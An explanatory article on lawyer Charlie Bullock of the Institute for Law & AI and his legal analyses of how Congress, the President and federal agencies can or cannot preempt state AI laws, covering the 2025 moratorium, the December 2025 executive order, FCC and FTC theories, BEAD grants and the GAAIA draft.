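# Charlie Bullock: career and legal work on AI regulation

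## Career, role at the Institute for Law &amp; AI, and the legal background

Charlie Bullock is an American lawyer who writes about who may regulate advanced artificial intelligence in the United States: the states, Congress, or federal agencies acting under statutes that predate the technology. He is Senior Policy Director for U.S. law and policy at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organisation based mainly in Washington, DC, and Cambridge, England, where he was a senior research fellow until 2026.

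Bullock has written about two federal attempts in 2025 to limit state AI laws. In June, a budget bill in Congress included a proposal to bar states from enforcing most AI laws for up to ten years, but the Senate voted almost unanimously to remove it. On December 11, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge or discourage state AI laws. Bullock doubts that a president can do much to limit state laws without Congress. He accepts that Congress can override them, but wants it to do so gradually, displacing narrow categories of state law in exchange for substantive federal rules.

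### Education and career

Bullock earned his J.D. from Yale Law School in 2020 and was an editor of the Yale Journal on Regulation, according to his author page at Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. The page lists his particular focus as administrative law, which governs what government agencies may do and how. His published biographies do not mention any legal practice or clerkship between Yale and LawAI, when he joined LawAI, or why he moved to AI. He was not among the four people LawAI's predecessor hired in 2022, but he was publishing with LawAI by May 2024.

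AI Frontiers' *Charlie Bullock*, the author page for an article of July 6, 2026, still lists him as a Senior Research Fellow. By October 30, LawAI's *Charlie Bullock*, his staff profile, listed him as Senior Policy Director. According to LawAI, he advises state and federal policymakers and publishes research on legal questions that matter in practice for American AI policy. He also speaks in public, for instance at a February 2026 Harvard event on the moratorium and the role of the states, listed in Berkman Klein Center's *Charlie Bullock*.

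### The Institute for Law & AI

LawAI grew out of the Legal Priorities Project, which had a much broader scope. According to the EA Forum's *Institute for Law and AI*, the idea came from an effective altruism group at Harvard Law School. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. LawAI's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy* dates the project's start to 2019, when Christoph Winter and Eric Martínez met at Harvard and launched it with help from Cullen O'Keefe and Jonas Freund. The EA Forum entry gives the founding year as 2020 and reports that, by July 2022, the project had received nearly $1.2 million from the Future Fund and smaller sums from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Effective Altruism Funds.

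AI was then one of several concerns. In its report on 2022, the Legal Priorities Project described its purpose as legal research to reduce existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects. Its output that year covered subjects including extreme climate change, biosecurity and the legal protection of future generations. It had the equivalent of 3.6 full-time researchers. For 2023 it planned to shift toward AI and write more for policymakers, and it hoped to hire a senior researcher with a background in U.S. law to work on risks from advanced AI. Bullock later did this kind of work. The organisation eventually dropped its other subjects and had taken its present name by July 2024.

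LawAI has grown quickly since then. *Annual Report 2025* (2026) states that its staff rose from 20 to 28 over the year, across a U.S. team, an EU team and a third team for more speculative legal research. The U.S. team divides its work into institutions and procedures, the regulation of computing hardware, and liability and insurance. Most of Bullock's writing falls under institutions and procedures, which mainly concerns what authority regulators already have and what more they would need. The team also drafts model legislation, reviews proposed policy and briefs legislative staff. LawAI says it works across party lines and has no party affiliation.

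LawAI gave this kind of advice during the fight over the 2025 moratorium. Republicans had put the proposal into a budget reconciliation bill, which can pass the Senate by simple majority but, under the Senate's Byrd Rule, may not include provisions unrelated to the budget. LawAI published a commentary concluding that the moratorium raised significant problems under that rule. It then briefed congressional staff on the rule, on the federal broadband grants to which the proposal had become tied, and on the lawsuits that states might face. By its own account, it became the "go-to advisor" on such questions that June. The Senate rejected the proposal by 99 votes to 1, according to Tech Policy Press' *Stopping AI Harm Starts With Protecting Whistleblowers*, but the vote does not confirm LawAI's influence, because so large a margin is hard to attribute to any legal memo.

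### Collaborators

Christoph Winter, LawAI's founder and director, is also an assistant professor of law and AI at the University of Cambridge. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) sets out the strategy that now guides much of LawAI's work, which is to avoid heavy regulation for now while building up the government's capacity to regulate well later. The essay is dated April 20, 2026, but Mackenzie Arnold, who runs the U.S. team, gave a talk on the idea under the same name at Harvard on April 30, 2025 (Berkman Klein Center, *Mackenzie Arnold*). The idea therefore probably took shape within the team well before Winter and Bullock wrote it up.

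Bullock has co-written more pieces with Arnold than with any other colleague. Arnold studied law at Harvard and clerked for a judge on the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit. Together they have written about the moratorium, in the days before the Senate vote, and about whistleblowers. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) begins with the news in May 2024 that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign very broad nondisclosure and nondisparagement agreements or lose equity they had already earned. An employee who signed could not have criticised the company, even based on public facts. OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms.

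The article discusses a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, whose main provisions Bullock explained in a Lawfare podcast interview, *A Right to Warn*. The bill would protect an employee who discloses a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, even if nobody has broken a law. It would also stop companies from making employees sign away that protection. The first provision matters more for AI than for most industries because there are few AI-specific laws for a company to break. A whistleblower statute that covers only reports of lawbreaking therefore does little for an engineer who thinks a model is dangerous.

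Bullock and Arnold (2025) had already addressed whistleblower protections in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, their comments to a group advising California on frontier AI. They called the protections "light-touch, innovation-friendly interventions". The law that California passed that September protects whistleblowers, though this does not prove that the comments influenced it.

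In 2024, Bullock, Arnold and Winter wrote a long memorandum with Suzanne Van Arsdale and Matthijs Maas on what the federal government could do about AI without new legislation. The memo is also a good introduction to the law behind Bullock's later arguments.

### Preemption, statutes and executive orders

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. It rests on the Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the Constitution, under which valid federal law prevails over conflicting state law. The clause still leaves states a lot of room to regulate where Congress has not explicitly preempted them. *Constitution Breakdown #9* (2026), a 99% Invisible podcast episode with former White House science official Alondra Nelson, applies this point to AI.

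Congress can preempt state law by saying so in a statute ("no state may..."). Where a statute is silent, a court can still find preemption if a company could not obey both the federal and state laws, if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do, or if federal law covers a field so thoroughly that it leaves no room for the states. A federal agency's regulation can also preempt state law if a statute gives the agency power to issue it. Preemption therefore always depends on an act of Congress. A company that argues a state AI law is preempted has to identify one, and Congress has passed very little about AI.

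An executive order is an instruction from the President to the executive branch. It can direct an agency to use its existing powers, but it cannot create new ones, and it does not by itself repeal a state law or bind a private company.

President Biden's 2023 order on AI, Executive Order 14110, shows how this works. In the memo *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) trace the chain of authority behind its best-known provision, which told the Department of Commerce to make developers of powerful models report on their training, security measures and safety test results. The President could not impose this on private companies by executive order alone, so the order invoked the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, without saying which part. Bullock and colleagues infer from the wording that it relied mainly on section 705,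 which lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" for national defense. An earlier executive order had delegated that power to Commerce. Critics in the Republican Party and the technology industry argued that the Act was about production, not restriction, which Bullock and colleagues call legally dubious. No court decided the point, because nobody had sued by the time of the memo and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The revocation shows another weakness of executive orders, that the next President can cancel them with a signature.

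More broadly, Bullock and colleagues examined in the memo whether existing statutes could support a full system of "AI Oversight", in which the government would track and license the hardware for frontier models, the training of those models and their release. They reviewed eleven groups of legal authorities, from export controls to the Atomic Energy Act, and concluded that these could not support the full system, although several could support parts of it. A comprehensive licensing regime would almost certainly need new legislation, and they added that the executive branch should not normally create such regimes by fiat.

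That answer has looked somewhat weaker since June 2026, when the Trump administration in effect limited how Anthropic could deploy its Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), describes the result as a de facto licensing scheme. The executive branch can evidently do more without Congress than a bare "no" suggests, at least when it is dealing with a handful of companies. This is still far from the standing system discussed in the memo, which would track hardware and license every frontier model.

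An agency that relies on a statute still has to persuade a court to accept its reading of that statute. Bullock (2024) discussed this in *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?*, while the Supreme Court was considering whether to change the rules. Under *Chevron*, a 1984 decision, a court accepted an agency's reading of a statute if the text was ambiguous and the reading was reasonable. His example is a Department of Energy rule on electric motors. The statute covered "small electric motors", the department applied it to motors of up to three horsepower, and manufacturers objected that anything above one horsepower was not small. The court found the word ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable, so it upheld the rule. Without *Chevron*, the court would have looked for the best reading of "small", and the manufacturers would have had a better chance of winning.

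Bullock expected the loss of *Chevron* deference to affect AI regulation especially severely, because old statutes leave many gaps when applied to a new technology, and *Chevron* had let agencies fill them. He suggested that Congress grant agencies discretion explicitly, for example by authorising the Department of Commerce to define "frontier model" as it sees fit. A court would then ask only whether the agency had stayed within its grant. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in June 2024, a month after the piece appeared. Bullock was concerned then that agencies would be too weak to regulate AI, but the ruling now also makes it harder for an agency to read an old statute as overriding state AI laws.

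### The state frontier AI laws

The state laws that most directly affect frontier developers are California's SB 53 (also called TFAIA), New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's AISMA. All three require large developers to disclose how they handle catastrophic risk, and AISMA also requires audits.

California's law, SB 53, came first. As enacted in 2025, its main duties fall on companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a company must publicly explain how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, which is a transparency requirement, and must then follow the framework it publishes. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. SB 53 also has a reporting requirement, under which the company must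 notify a government agency, the state's Office of Emergency Services, of serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours for incident reports. Neither state requires developers to get permission before releasing a model.

### Main publications

- May 2024: *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?*
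- July 2024: *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*
- June 2025: *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*
- 2025: *The AI Moratorium-the Blackburn Amendment and New Requirements for "Generally Applicable" Laws*
- 2025: *AI Federalism: The Right Way to Do Preemption*
- December 2025: *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*
- April 2026: *Radical Optionality*
- July 2026: *AI Governance Needs Radical Optionality*
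- July 2026: *Congress Should Do Something*
- October 2026: *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions*

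## What the President and federal agencies can do to state AI laws without Congress

President Trump's order of December 2025 relies on four main legal theories. Bullock thinks three of them would probably fail in court, and he is unsure about the fourth, which concerns federal grant money.

Bullock analysed the theories twice within a month. *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption* (2025) responded on November 20 to a draft that had leaked the day before. *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (2025) updated the analysis after the President signed a nearly identical text.

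The order sets up an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to sue states. The Department of Commerce must publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws, and agencies must look for grants they can withhold from states with such laws. The order also gives tasks to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers. The leaked draft had criticised Colorado's AI law and California's SB 53, but the signed order names only Colorado's. Bullock therefore lowered his estimate of the chance that the administration would target SB 53 from "virtually certain" to "merely probable".

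### The dormant commerce clause

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate interstate commerce. Courts infer from this that the states are limited even when Congress has not acted, a doctrine known as the dormant commerce clause. The doctrine is useful to the Task Force because a lawsuit based on it does not require a federal AI statute.

Bullock reads the order as relying on an argument from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) concede that few state AI proposals openly discriminate against out-of-state companies, but argue that the proposals burden the rest of the country too much. New York's RAISE Act, for example, covers any model "deployed" in the state, so a developer elsewhere could be liable because another company built a New York service on its model. A developer that releases its model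 openly cannot control where people use it, so it cannot avoid the law by staying out of New York. Perault and Ramaswamy also doubt the benefits, since assessing catastrophic risks may draw a small company's effort away from more routine safety problems.

Their legal test comes from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which a law that does not discriminate can still be invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" relative to its local benefits.

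Bullock first responds by citing *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). In that case, the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from cruelly confined pigs, despite the ban's large effects on farmers in other states. He reads the majority as holding that a state law is generally safe unless it purposefully favours in-state businesses over out-of-state ones.

He also thinks the AI laws would survive under *Pike* itself. In that case, Arizona wanted cantaloupes grown in the state to be packed there too, and its only interest was helping its growers. The Court pointed out that the case did not involve safety legislation, where it had long accepted local regulation. The state frontier AI laws are safety legislation. To strike down the RAISE Act, a judge would have to disagree with New York's legislature and decide that the law's safety benefits are slight. Bullock thinks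 it unlikely that any federal court would substitute its own policy judgment for the legislature's.

Bullock is a little unfair when he says that advocates on the other side often ignore *Ross*. Perault and Ramaswamy discuss the case at length. They point out that six justices wanted to keep the *Pike* test and that four would have struck down even the pork law. They also note that the Court relied on farmers being able to comply everywhere, separate their California supply or stop selling in the state. If AI developers lack those options, *Ross* is a weaker precedent. R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* also argues that AI is tied to interstate commerce differently from pork.

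*Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* (2026), an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, replies that companies can now locate their users and switch features off state by state. In *Pataki*, a federal court struck down a New York law on online adult content because websites at the time could not tell New Yorkers from anyone else. The Supreme Court recognised this change in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), but that was a free speech case, so it supports the point only indirectly.

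The reply is more convincing for a chatbot that a company runs on its own servers than for a model that anyone can download. But Bullock has the stronger argument on the frontier laws that states have enacted, because those laws apply to large developers and mostly avoid the burden on startups that is central to Perault and Ramaswamy's case.

Bullock called the commerce clause argument "legally meritless" in his November commentary and "legally dubious" in December. He did not explain the softer wording, and his reasoning was almost the same, though the December sentence covers more laws, which may call for a milder word. In both commentaries, he wrote that the argument was unlikely to succeed in court, but that a law would probably be unconstitutional if, for example, it burdened out-of-state developers while exempting those in the state. He had not read every state bill, so he thought it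 "entirely possible" that the Task Force would win a case somewhere.

The order also directs the Task Force to challenge state laws that existing federal regulations preempt. Bullock expected "slim pickings" because little federal AI regulation existed and a company harmed by a preempted law could sue without the government's help.

### Federal grant money

Bullock considers the grant provisions the part of the order most likely to affect state legislation. A state might drop an AI bill to protect its federal funding, even though the provisions do not preempt any state law.

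The main target is the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment programme (BEAD), which Congress created in 2021 with $42.45 billion to extend high-speed internet. The Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) runs it. In June 2025 NTIA withdrew its approval for all "non-deployment" spending, meaning uses other than building networks. This left it unclear what would happen to more than an estimated $21 billion. The order directs Commerce to deny that money to states with "onerous" AI laws, as far as federal law allows.

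The basic objection is that Congress set a formula for dividing the money and did not let NTIA withhold it for unrelated reasons. The order's stated connection is that a patchwork of state AI laws threatens broadband deployment. Bullock finds this hard to take seriously because a law that makes AI companies publish safety information has no realistic effect on anyone's ability to build a network. The 2025 moratorium also used BEAD money as leverage, but it was a bill in Congress, and Congress can attach conditions that an agency cannot create on its own. Its final drafts put BEAD money at risk only for states that accepted a share of $500 million in new funding.

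A recent case favours the states. In early November 2025, a federal court in Rhode Island ruled that the Department of Transportation had acted unlawfully by requiring grant recipients to help enforce federal immigration law. The court found that the department had exceeded its authority under the grant statutes. It also found that the department had acted arbitrarily, in breach of the Administrative Procedure Act, which sets standards for agency decisions. Finally, it held that the requirement violated the Constitution's Spending Clause, which limits the conditions the federal government can attach to grants.

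In November Bullock thought states could make all three arguments about BEAD. By December he had found two obstacles in the BEAD statute. The first, 47 U.S.C. § 1702(o), exempts NTIA's BEAD decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, which makes the second argument much harder. The other is § 1702(n). In lawsuits brought under the statute, it essentially lets a court overturn an NTIA decision only for corruption, fraud or misconduct. States could reply that when they claim NTIA exceeded its powers, they are not suing under the statute. Courts sometimes accept this, but Bullock describes it as a narrow exception. He concluded that states would have "at least a decent chance" and that nobody could be sure.

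The threat could work even if it is illegal. A lawsuit might delay the money for years, and a state that wants broadband now may prefer to give up an AI bill. In its coverage of the order, *Fierce Network* reported a similar point from the analyst Blair Levin, that states might choose not to fight because they want their funds sooner. The pressure also varies by state. Bullock quotes the commentators Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry, who observed that small conservative states with large rural populations need BEAD money, while California and New York can do without it.

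Other grants are harder to assess. The federal government gives state and local governments about a trillion dollars a year, and agencies have discretion over more than a quarter of it. Bullock expects most of these grants to be safe because Congress never intended them as leverage over AI policy, but some statutes may let an agency refuse a grant for almost any reason.

### The FCC and the Communications Act

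The order asks the FCC to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws, presumably including SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Bullock knows of no statute that gives the FCC the power to issue such a standard. The Biden administration had proposed reporting rules for AI developers under the Defense Production Act, but it did so through the Department of Commerce, not the FCC.

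That leaves the Communications Act, which gives the FCC authority over telecommunications services. Such services carry a customer's information from one place to another, whereas an AI model generates a response. In November Bullock wrote that precedents "clearly establish" that AI systems are neither telecommunications services nor "information services", another category in the Act. In December he mentioned only telecommunications services. Whether AI systems are information services is more open to argument, because the Act defines that category broadly, to include generating and processing information via telecommunications.

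The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, has suggested a different route. In Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Plan Spurs FCC Review of State Regulations*, he says section 253 of the Act lets the FCC step in when a state law prohibits the deployment of "modern infrastructure". Industry groups urged the FCC to use section 253 against state AI laws, according to PYMNTS, a business news site. Twenty-three attorneys general replied that their states' laws, on subjects such as AI scams and rent-setting, were not "remotely related" to limiting telecommunications networks, according to *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down* by the law firm Duane Morris. The states have the stronger argument, because section 253 might reach a law that stopped a company from laying cable, but a duty to publish a safety framework doesn't stop a company from doing that.

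An inventive reading of the Act is harder to defend now that *Chevron* has been overruled. Courts now give an agency's view only *Skidmore* deference, which, as Bullock explained in 2024, means they must consider it respectfully but need follow it only if it is persuasive. He also noted that courts had deferred most on technical subjects that change quickly, so agencies had the most to lose on those subjects.

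The major questions doctrine is a second obstacle. The Supreme Court expects clear authorisation from Congress when an agency claims power over a matter of vast economic or political significance. Ambiguity in the Communications Act therefore no longer helps the FCC, and on a question as large as AI regulation it may defeat the agency's claim to authority.

Bullock is more confident in his assessment of the FCC route than of any other theory. He can also cite an opponent, Lawrence Spiwak, who strongly supports preemption but called the FCC route "a Quixotic exercise in futility" after studying it.

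### The FTC and Colorado's AI law

The fourth theory concerns state laws against discrimination by AI systems, especially Colorado's SB 24-205. That law required companies that develop or use AI for decisions such as hiring and mortgage lending to take "reasonable care" to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". According to the order, the law could force models to "produce false results" to avoid unequal effects on different groups. Under this theory, a state law that makes a company give its customers false results requires deception. The FTC Act prohibits deceptive business practices, so it would override the state law.

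Bullock calls SB 24-205 "a pretty bad law" with a "headache-inducing" list of record-keeping duties, but he thinks the states would probably win. Nothing in the law required an untruthful output. It defined algorithmic discrimination to include only *unlawful* differences in treatment or impact, so it could have required a false result only where another valid law already did. A false result also does not have to deceive anyone. Under FTC precedent, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material, and a company can avoid that by explaining what its system does.

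As far as Bullock could tell, the FTC had never used its power over deceptive practices to preempt a state civil rights or consumer protection law. The order requested only a policy statement, which he said generally cannot preempt anything by itself, though companies could cite it in court.

The FTC published its proposed statement in July 2026. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) that the FTC assumes AI companies have at least implicitly promised their users accurate answers. Under the proposal, a company that secretly steers a model toward another goal breaks that promise, even if it does so to comply with a state law. The company can avoid liability, however, by telling users clearly and prominently what the model is designed to do.

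That concession supports Bullock's argument, because a company can obey both the state law and the FTC Act if disclosure prevents deception. Arnold & Porter write that the FTC could fall back on arguing that state laws may be preempted as an obstacle to federal policy if they push developers to alter outputs in ways that are difficult to disclose fully. Bullock had only partly answered this argument, writing that even a law that encouraged false outputs would not necessarily lead to deception, especially since Colorado's law required extensive disclosures.

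Civil liberties groups have opposed the proposal too. EFF (2026) told the FTC that it cannot preempt state AI laws that Congress has not displaced, and ACLU (2026) called its use of the statute "unprecedented and legally unsupported".

### The predictions and the events of 2026

The Task Force has had few good targets so far. The Justice Department announced it in January 2026, but the department's only known court filings on state AI laws came in two lawsuits that Elon Musk's company xAI had already started.

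The first was in Colorado, where xAI sued over SB 24-205 on April 9 and the department moved to join on April 24. Justice Department (2026) said the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because it made companies prevent unintentional differences between groups while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. It is unclear whether the case was part of the Task Force's work. The department did not immediately respond when asked, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

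The clearest gap in Bullock's analysis is that he did not discuss equal protection. He had named the commerce clause and the Communications Act as the best theories available. He warned that the department's lawyers might think of something else, but doubted they would find a decisive argument for preempting state AI laws broadly. That narrower prediction has held, since an equal protection claim against an anti-discrimination law does not threaten a transparency law such as SB 53.

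The Colorado case did not settle the question. All sides, including the state's attorney general, asked the court to suspend its deadlines because the legislature might change the law. A magistrate judge then barred enforcement until after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction (Bloomberg Government, *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*, 2026). By July the legislature had replaced the law with a revised version. Bullock had predicted that Colorado might put up little resistance, because Governor Jared Polis and other leading state politicians already disliked the law. It is hard to tell how much federal pressure contributed, both because of that dislike and because the legislature had delayed the law before Trump signed the order.

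In the second case, xAI argues that a Minnesota ban on AI tools that "nudify" pictures of people violates the First Amendment. In August, the Justice Department filed a statement that took no position on whether the court should block the ban but warned that heavy state regulation could slow the industry (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). Neither filing seriously tested the commerce clause theory.

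The grant threat has mostly meant delay. Commerce's list of onerous laws and its BEAD conditions were due on March 11, but Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported that both were still missing on April 24. Commerce appears not to have published the list since. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators in February that the states would get the money, and in April he promised guidance within two months. The guidance had not appeared by late June, according to Community Networks' *Lawmakers Press Trump Admin To Stop Waffling On BEAD 'Non Deployment Funds'* (2026). Bullock's legal analysis of BEAD remains untested because there are no published conditions to challenge.

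Bullock's suggestion that the threat might discourage states has little support so far. By July 1, more than half the states had together enacted over 100 new AI laws (Brennen 2026, *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*). State lawmakers did turn to narrower bills, but Levy (2026, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*) links this to governors who had blocked broader ones as too hard on the industry. The national total could still hide an effect on conservative rural states that need the money, which is where Bullock expected one. NTIA may also have weakened its threat when its chief of staff said it would target only a handful of state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Lutnick Aiming for Non-Deployment Guidance ‘Over the Next Two Months’*).

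The two agency theories have not reached a court either. Carr said in December 2025 that the FCC would open a proceeding and was "open-minded on where that goes", according to FedScoop, but the agency is not known to have adopted a federal disclosure standard. The FTC released its statement almost four months late, on a 2–0 vote. It took comments until July 31, including one from 21 attorneys general, Colorado's among them, and does not appear to have issued a final version.

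## How Congress should preempt state AI laws

Congress, unlike the President, can displace state AI laws by passing a statute, and Bullock thinks it should eventually do so for frontier AI. Winter and Bullock want the federal government to have the main responsibility for regulating frontier models because companies offer them nationwide and only the federal government could realistically build the capacity to regulate them well. Bullock disagrees with most advocates of preemption about how much state law Congress should displace, and when. *AI Federalism* (Bullock 2025) argues that Congress should work issue by issue over a period of years, displacing a category of state law only after deciding what federal policy in that area should be.

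### Why he wants preemption to be narrow

The argument rests partly on how rarely Congress legislates. Winter and Bullock point out that only 27 bills became law in 2023. A broad ban on state AI laws would therefore be hard to reverse, and federal rules to replace them might not follow for years. In the meantime, neither the states nor Congress could respond to new risks. Lawmakers can also offer preemption in exchange for federal rules, so Congress would have less reason to agree on those rules later if it had already preempted state laws.

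The figure of 27 understates how active Congress is, because 2023 was an unusually slow year and the same Congress passed more than 200 laws in total. But very few of those laws concerned AI, so the premise still holds.

The rest of the argument draws on the history of electricity regulation. In the 1880s, power stations had to be within a few miles of their customers, and cities regulated them. Alternating current later carried power much farther, and states began to take over regulation in 1907. After courts struck down state rules on interstate sales, Congress gave a federal agency authority over wholesale interstate sales in 1935 and left retail sales to the states. State and local governments still license electricians and decide how deep to bury power lines. Bullock argues that nobody could have worked out this division five or ten years after the technology appeared.

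He accepts that Congress may sometimes preempt state laws without replacing them. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 barred states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services" and cut federal regulation of the same things. But Congress had decades of experience with air travel by then, and it left in place state laws on lost luggage, airport zoning and many other subjects.

Carnegie Endowment (2025) likewise found that Congress has typically replaced the state laws it preempted with a substantive federal rule. Winter and Bullock go further and call narrow, step-by-step preemption the only approach the United States has ever taken to an emerging technology. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 fits their claim only in part. Its ban on state taxes on internet access was narrow, as Bullock says, but Congress passed it when the commercial internet was only a few years old.

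*AI Federalism* turns this history into four rules:

- The scope of preemption should match the scope of the federal policy that comes with it.
- Preemption should cover narrow categories of state law that Congress understands.
- If Congress wants no regulation at all in some area, it should decide that deliberately.
- Preemption should leave room for Congress and the states to revise the division of labour, which for AI probably means a period of about two years.

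The purest form of the first rule is one-to-one preemption, in which Congress displaces a type of state law only when it replaces it with a federal rule on the same matter. For example, a federal transparency requirement for frontier developers would displace only state transparency requirements for those developers.

Bullock does not apply the first rule very strictly. He writes that a proposal by the policy analyst Dean Ball strikes roughly the right balance. The proposal would preempt state laws on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure mandates and mental health in exchange for a federal transparency law, although those subjects have little to do with frontier transparency. Bullock seems to care more that Ball names the categories clearly than that they match the federal policy.

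The main weakness of the approach is that it needs Congress to act repeatedly, while the argument for it assumes that Congress seldom acts. Winter and Bullock admit that this will be hard. They answer that Congress usually attaches preemption to a bill that also creates federal rules, so a one-to-one trade takes only one bill. That makes each trade easier, but Congress would still have to make many of them.

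### The 2025 moratorium

The House passed the moratorium in May 2025. It covered any state law "regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, as Axios (2025) reported. It made a few exceptions, notably for "generally applicable" laws, which do not single out AI.

By Bullock's rules, the ban was about as bad as preemption could be. It covered nearly every law aimed at AI and came with no federal rules. An equivalent ban in 1978 would have stopped states from regulating airplanes at all. Most supporters said Congress would write the federal rules later, rather than defending the ban as deregulation. Bullock considers this the wrong order, because a ban on state laws also stops everyone from learning which ones work.

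The moratorium also had a constitutional problem. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Supreme Court has held that Congress cannot just forbid states to legislate in a field; it must also regulate the private companies in it. The moratorium's defenders could have replied that it gave AI companies a federal right to operate free of certain state rules. The Court has treated the Airline Deregulation Act as valid because it gives airlines a similar right.

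In the Senate, the moratorium became a condition on broadband grants, and LawAI began publishing commentaries on the drafts. In *The AI Moratorium*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) found that a state that took a share of the new money and later broke the moratorium, even by accident, could lose its existing broadband grant as well. They also thought companies could probably sue to enforce the moratorium, because the text flatly prohibited states from enforcing AI laws and courts had let airlines sue under similar wording.

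The Byrd Rule required the moratorium, as a condition on spending, to be a "necessary term or condition" of the grants. Arnold and Bullock (2025) argued in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* that a state's promise not to enforce its AI laws could meet that test, but that the right to sue could not, because it exposed the state to lawsuits from companies with no part in the grant.

The last version was a compromise between Senator Ted Cruz, who sponsored the moratorium in the Senate, and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. It cut the period to five years and was meant to protect laws such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which bans copying musicians' voices without permission. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, concluded on June 29 that it would probably fail to protect them. The text exempted such laws only if they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI,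 and the ELVIS Act's burden falls almost entirely on AI companies. Arnold and Bullock argued that the comma between the list of exempt laws and this condition suggests that the condition applied to every item, though a supporter could argue that it applied only to the last.

Blackburn then joined Senator Maria Cantwell in sponsoring the amendment that removed the moratorium. The Senate adopted it early on July 1, according to the law firm Mintz (2025).

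What counts as a generally applicable law still matters after the moratorium, because later preemption proposals use the same phrase. Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, reports that LawAI found no case that settles what the phrase would mean for AI. SB 53 is clearly not generally applicable, since it regulates only AI companies. The ELVIS Act is harder to classify, because it covers any technology that copies a voice, but the legislature plainly passed it in response to AI. Bullock expects courts to disagree.

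### The federal framework in GAAIA

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (GAAIA) is a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on June 4, 2026. Obernolte, who had supported the moratorium, this time accepted substantial federal regulation, and Trahan accepted broad preemption in return.

Eight days later the Trump administration gave Bullock a new argument for legislation. It used export controls to forbid Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice meant withdrawing the model from the public. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) objects to how the government acted but takes no position on whether the danger justified the order. He argues that officials seem to have had no plan, and that they gave Anthropic no due process and relied on legally doubtful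 powers that Congress had not written with AI in mind. He expects the executive branch to keep handling dangerous models this way, case by case, unless Congress passes a statute.

The episode is a good argument for legislation in general but a weaker one for this draft. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists audits, publication duties, and fines and injunctions for violations, but no power to hold back a dangerous model whose developer has followed the rules. The administration might well have used export controls even if GAAIA had been law as drafted.

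Even so, Bullock calls GAAIA the best federal framework for frontier AI introduced so far. It would turn the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that evaluates frontier models, into a regulator with $100 million a year in funding. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, much as they do under SB 53. They would also have to hire independent auditors. Fines could reach $1 million a day.

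Bullock is most impressed by the power GAAIA would give the Department of Commerce to make detailed rules. A company can comply with SB 53 by publishing a document that covers the required topics but says little about any of them. He gives the example of xAI, whose published framework he describes as barebones. California has no realistic way to make xAI improve it. Under GAAIA, the department could set a "minimum quality" for such documents.

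The same power matters for audits. Illinois's AISMA requires auditors to be competent and follow generally accepted standards, but the state has no explicit power to define those requirements. Because each AI company chooses and pays its own auditor, Bullock expects auditors to compete for business by going easy on their clients, with only the uncertain threat of a lawsuit to stop them. He does not blame the drafters, since he thinks Illinois lacks the capacity to run a complex programme for companies in other states.

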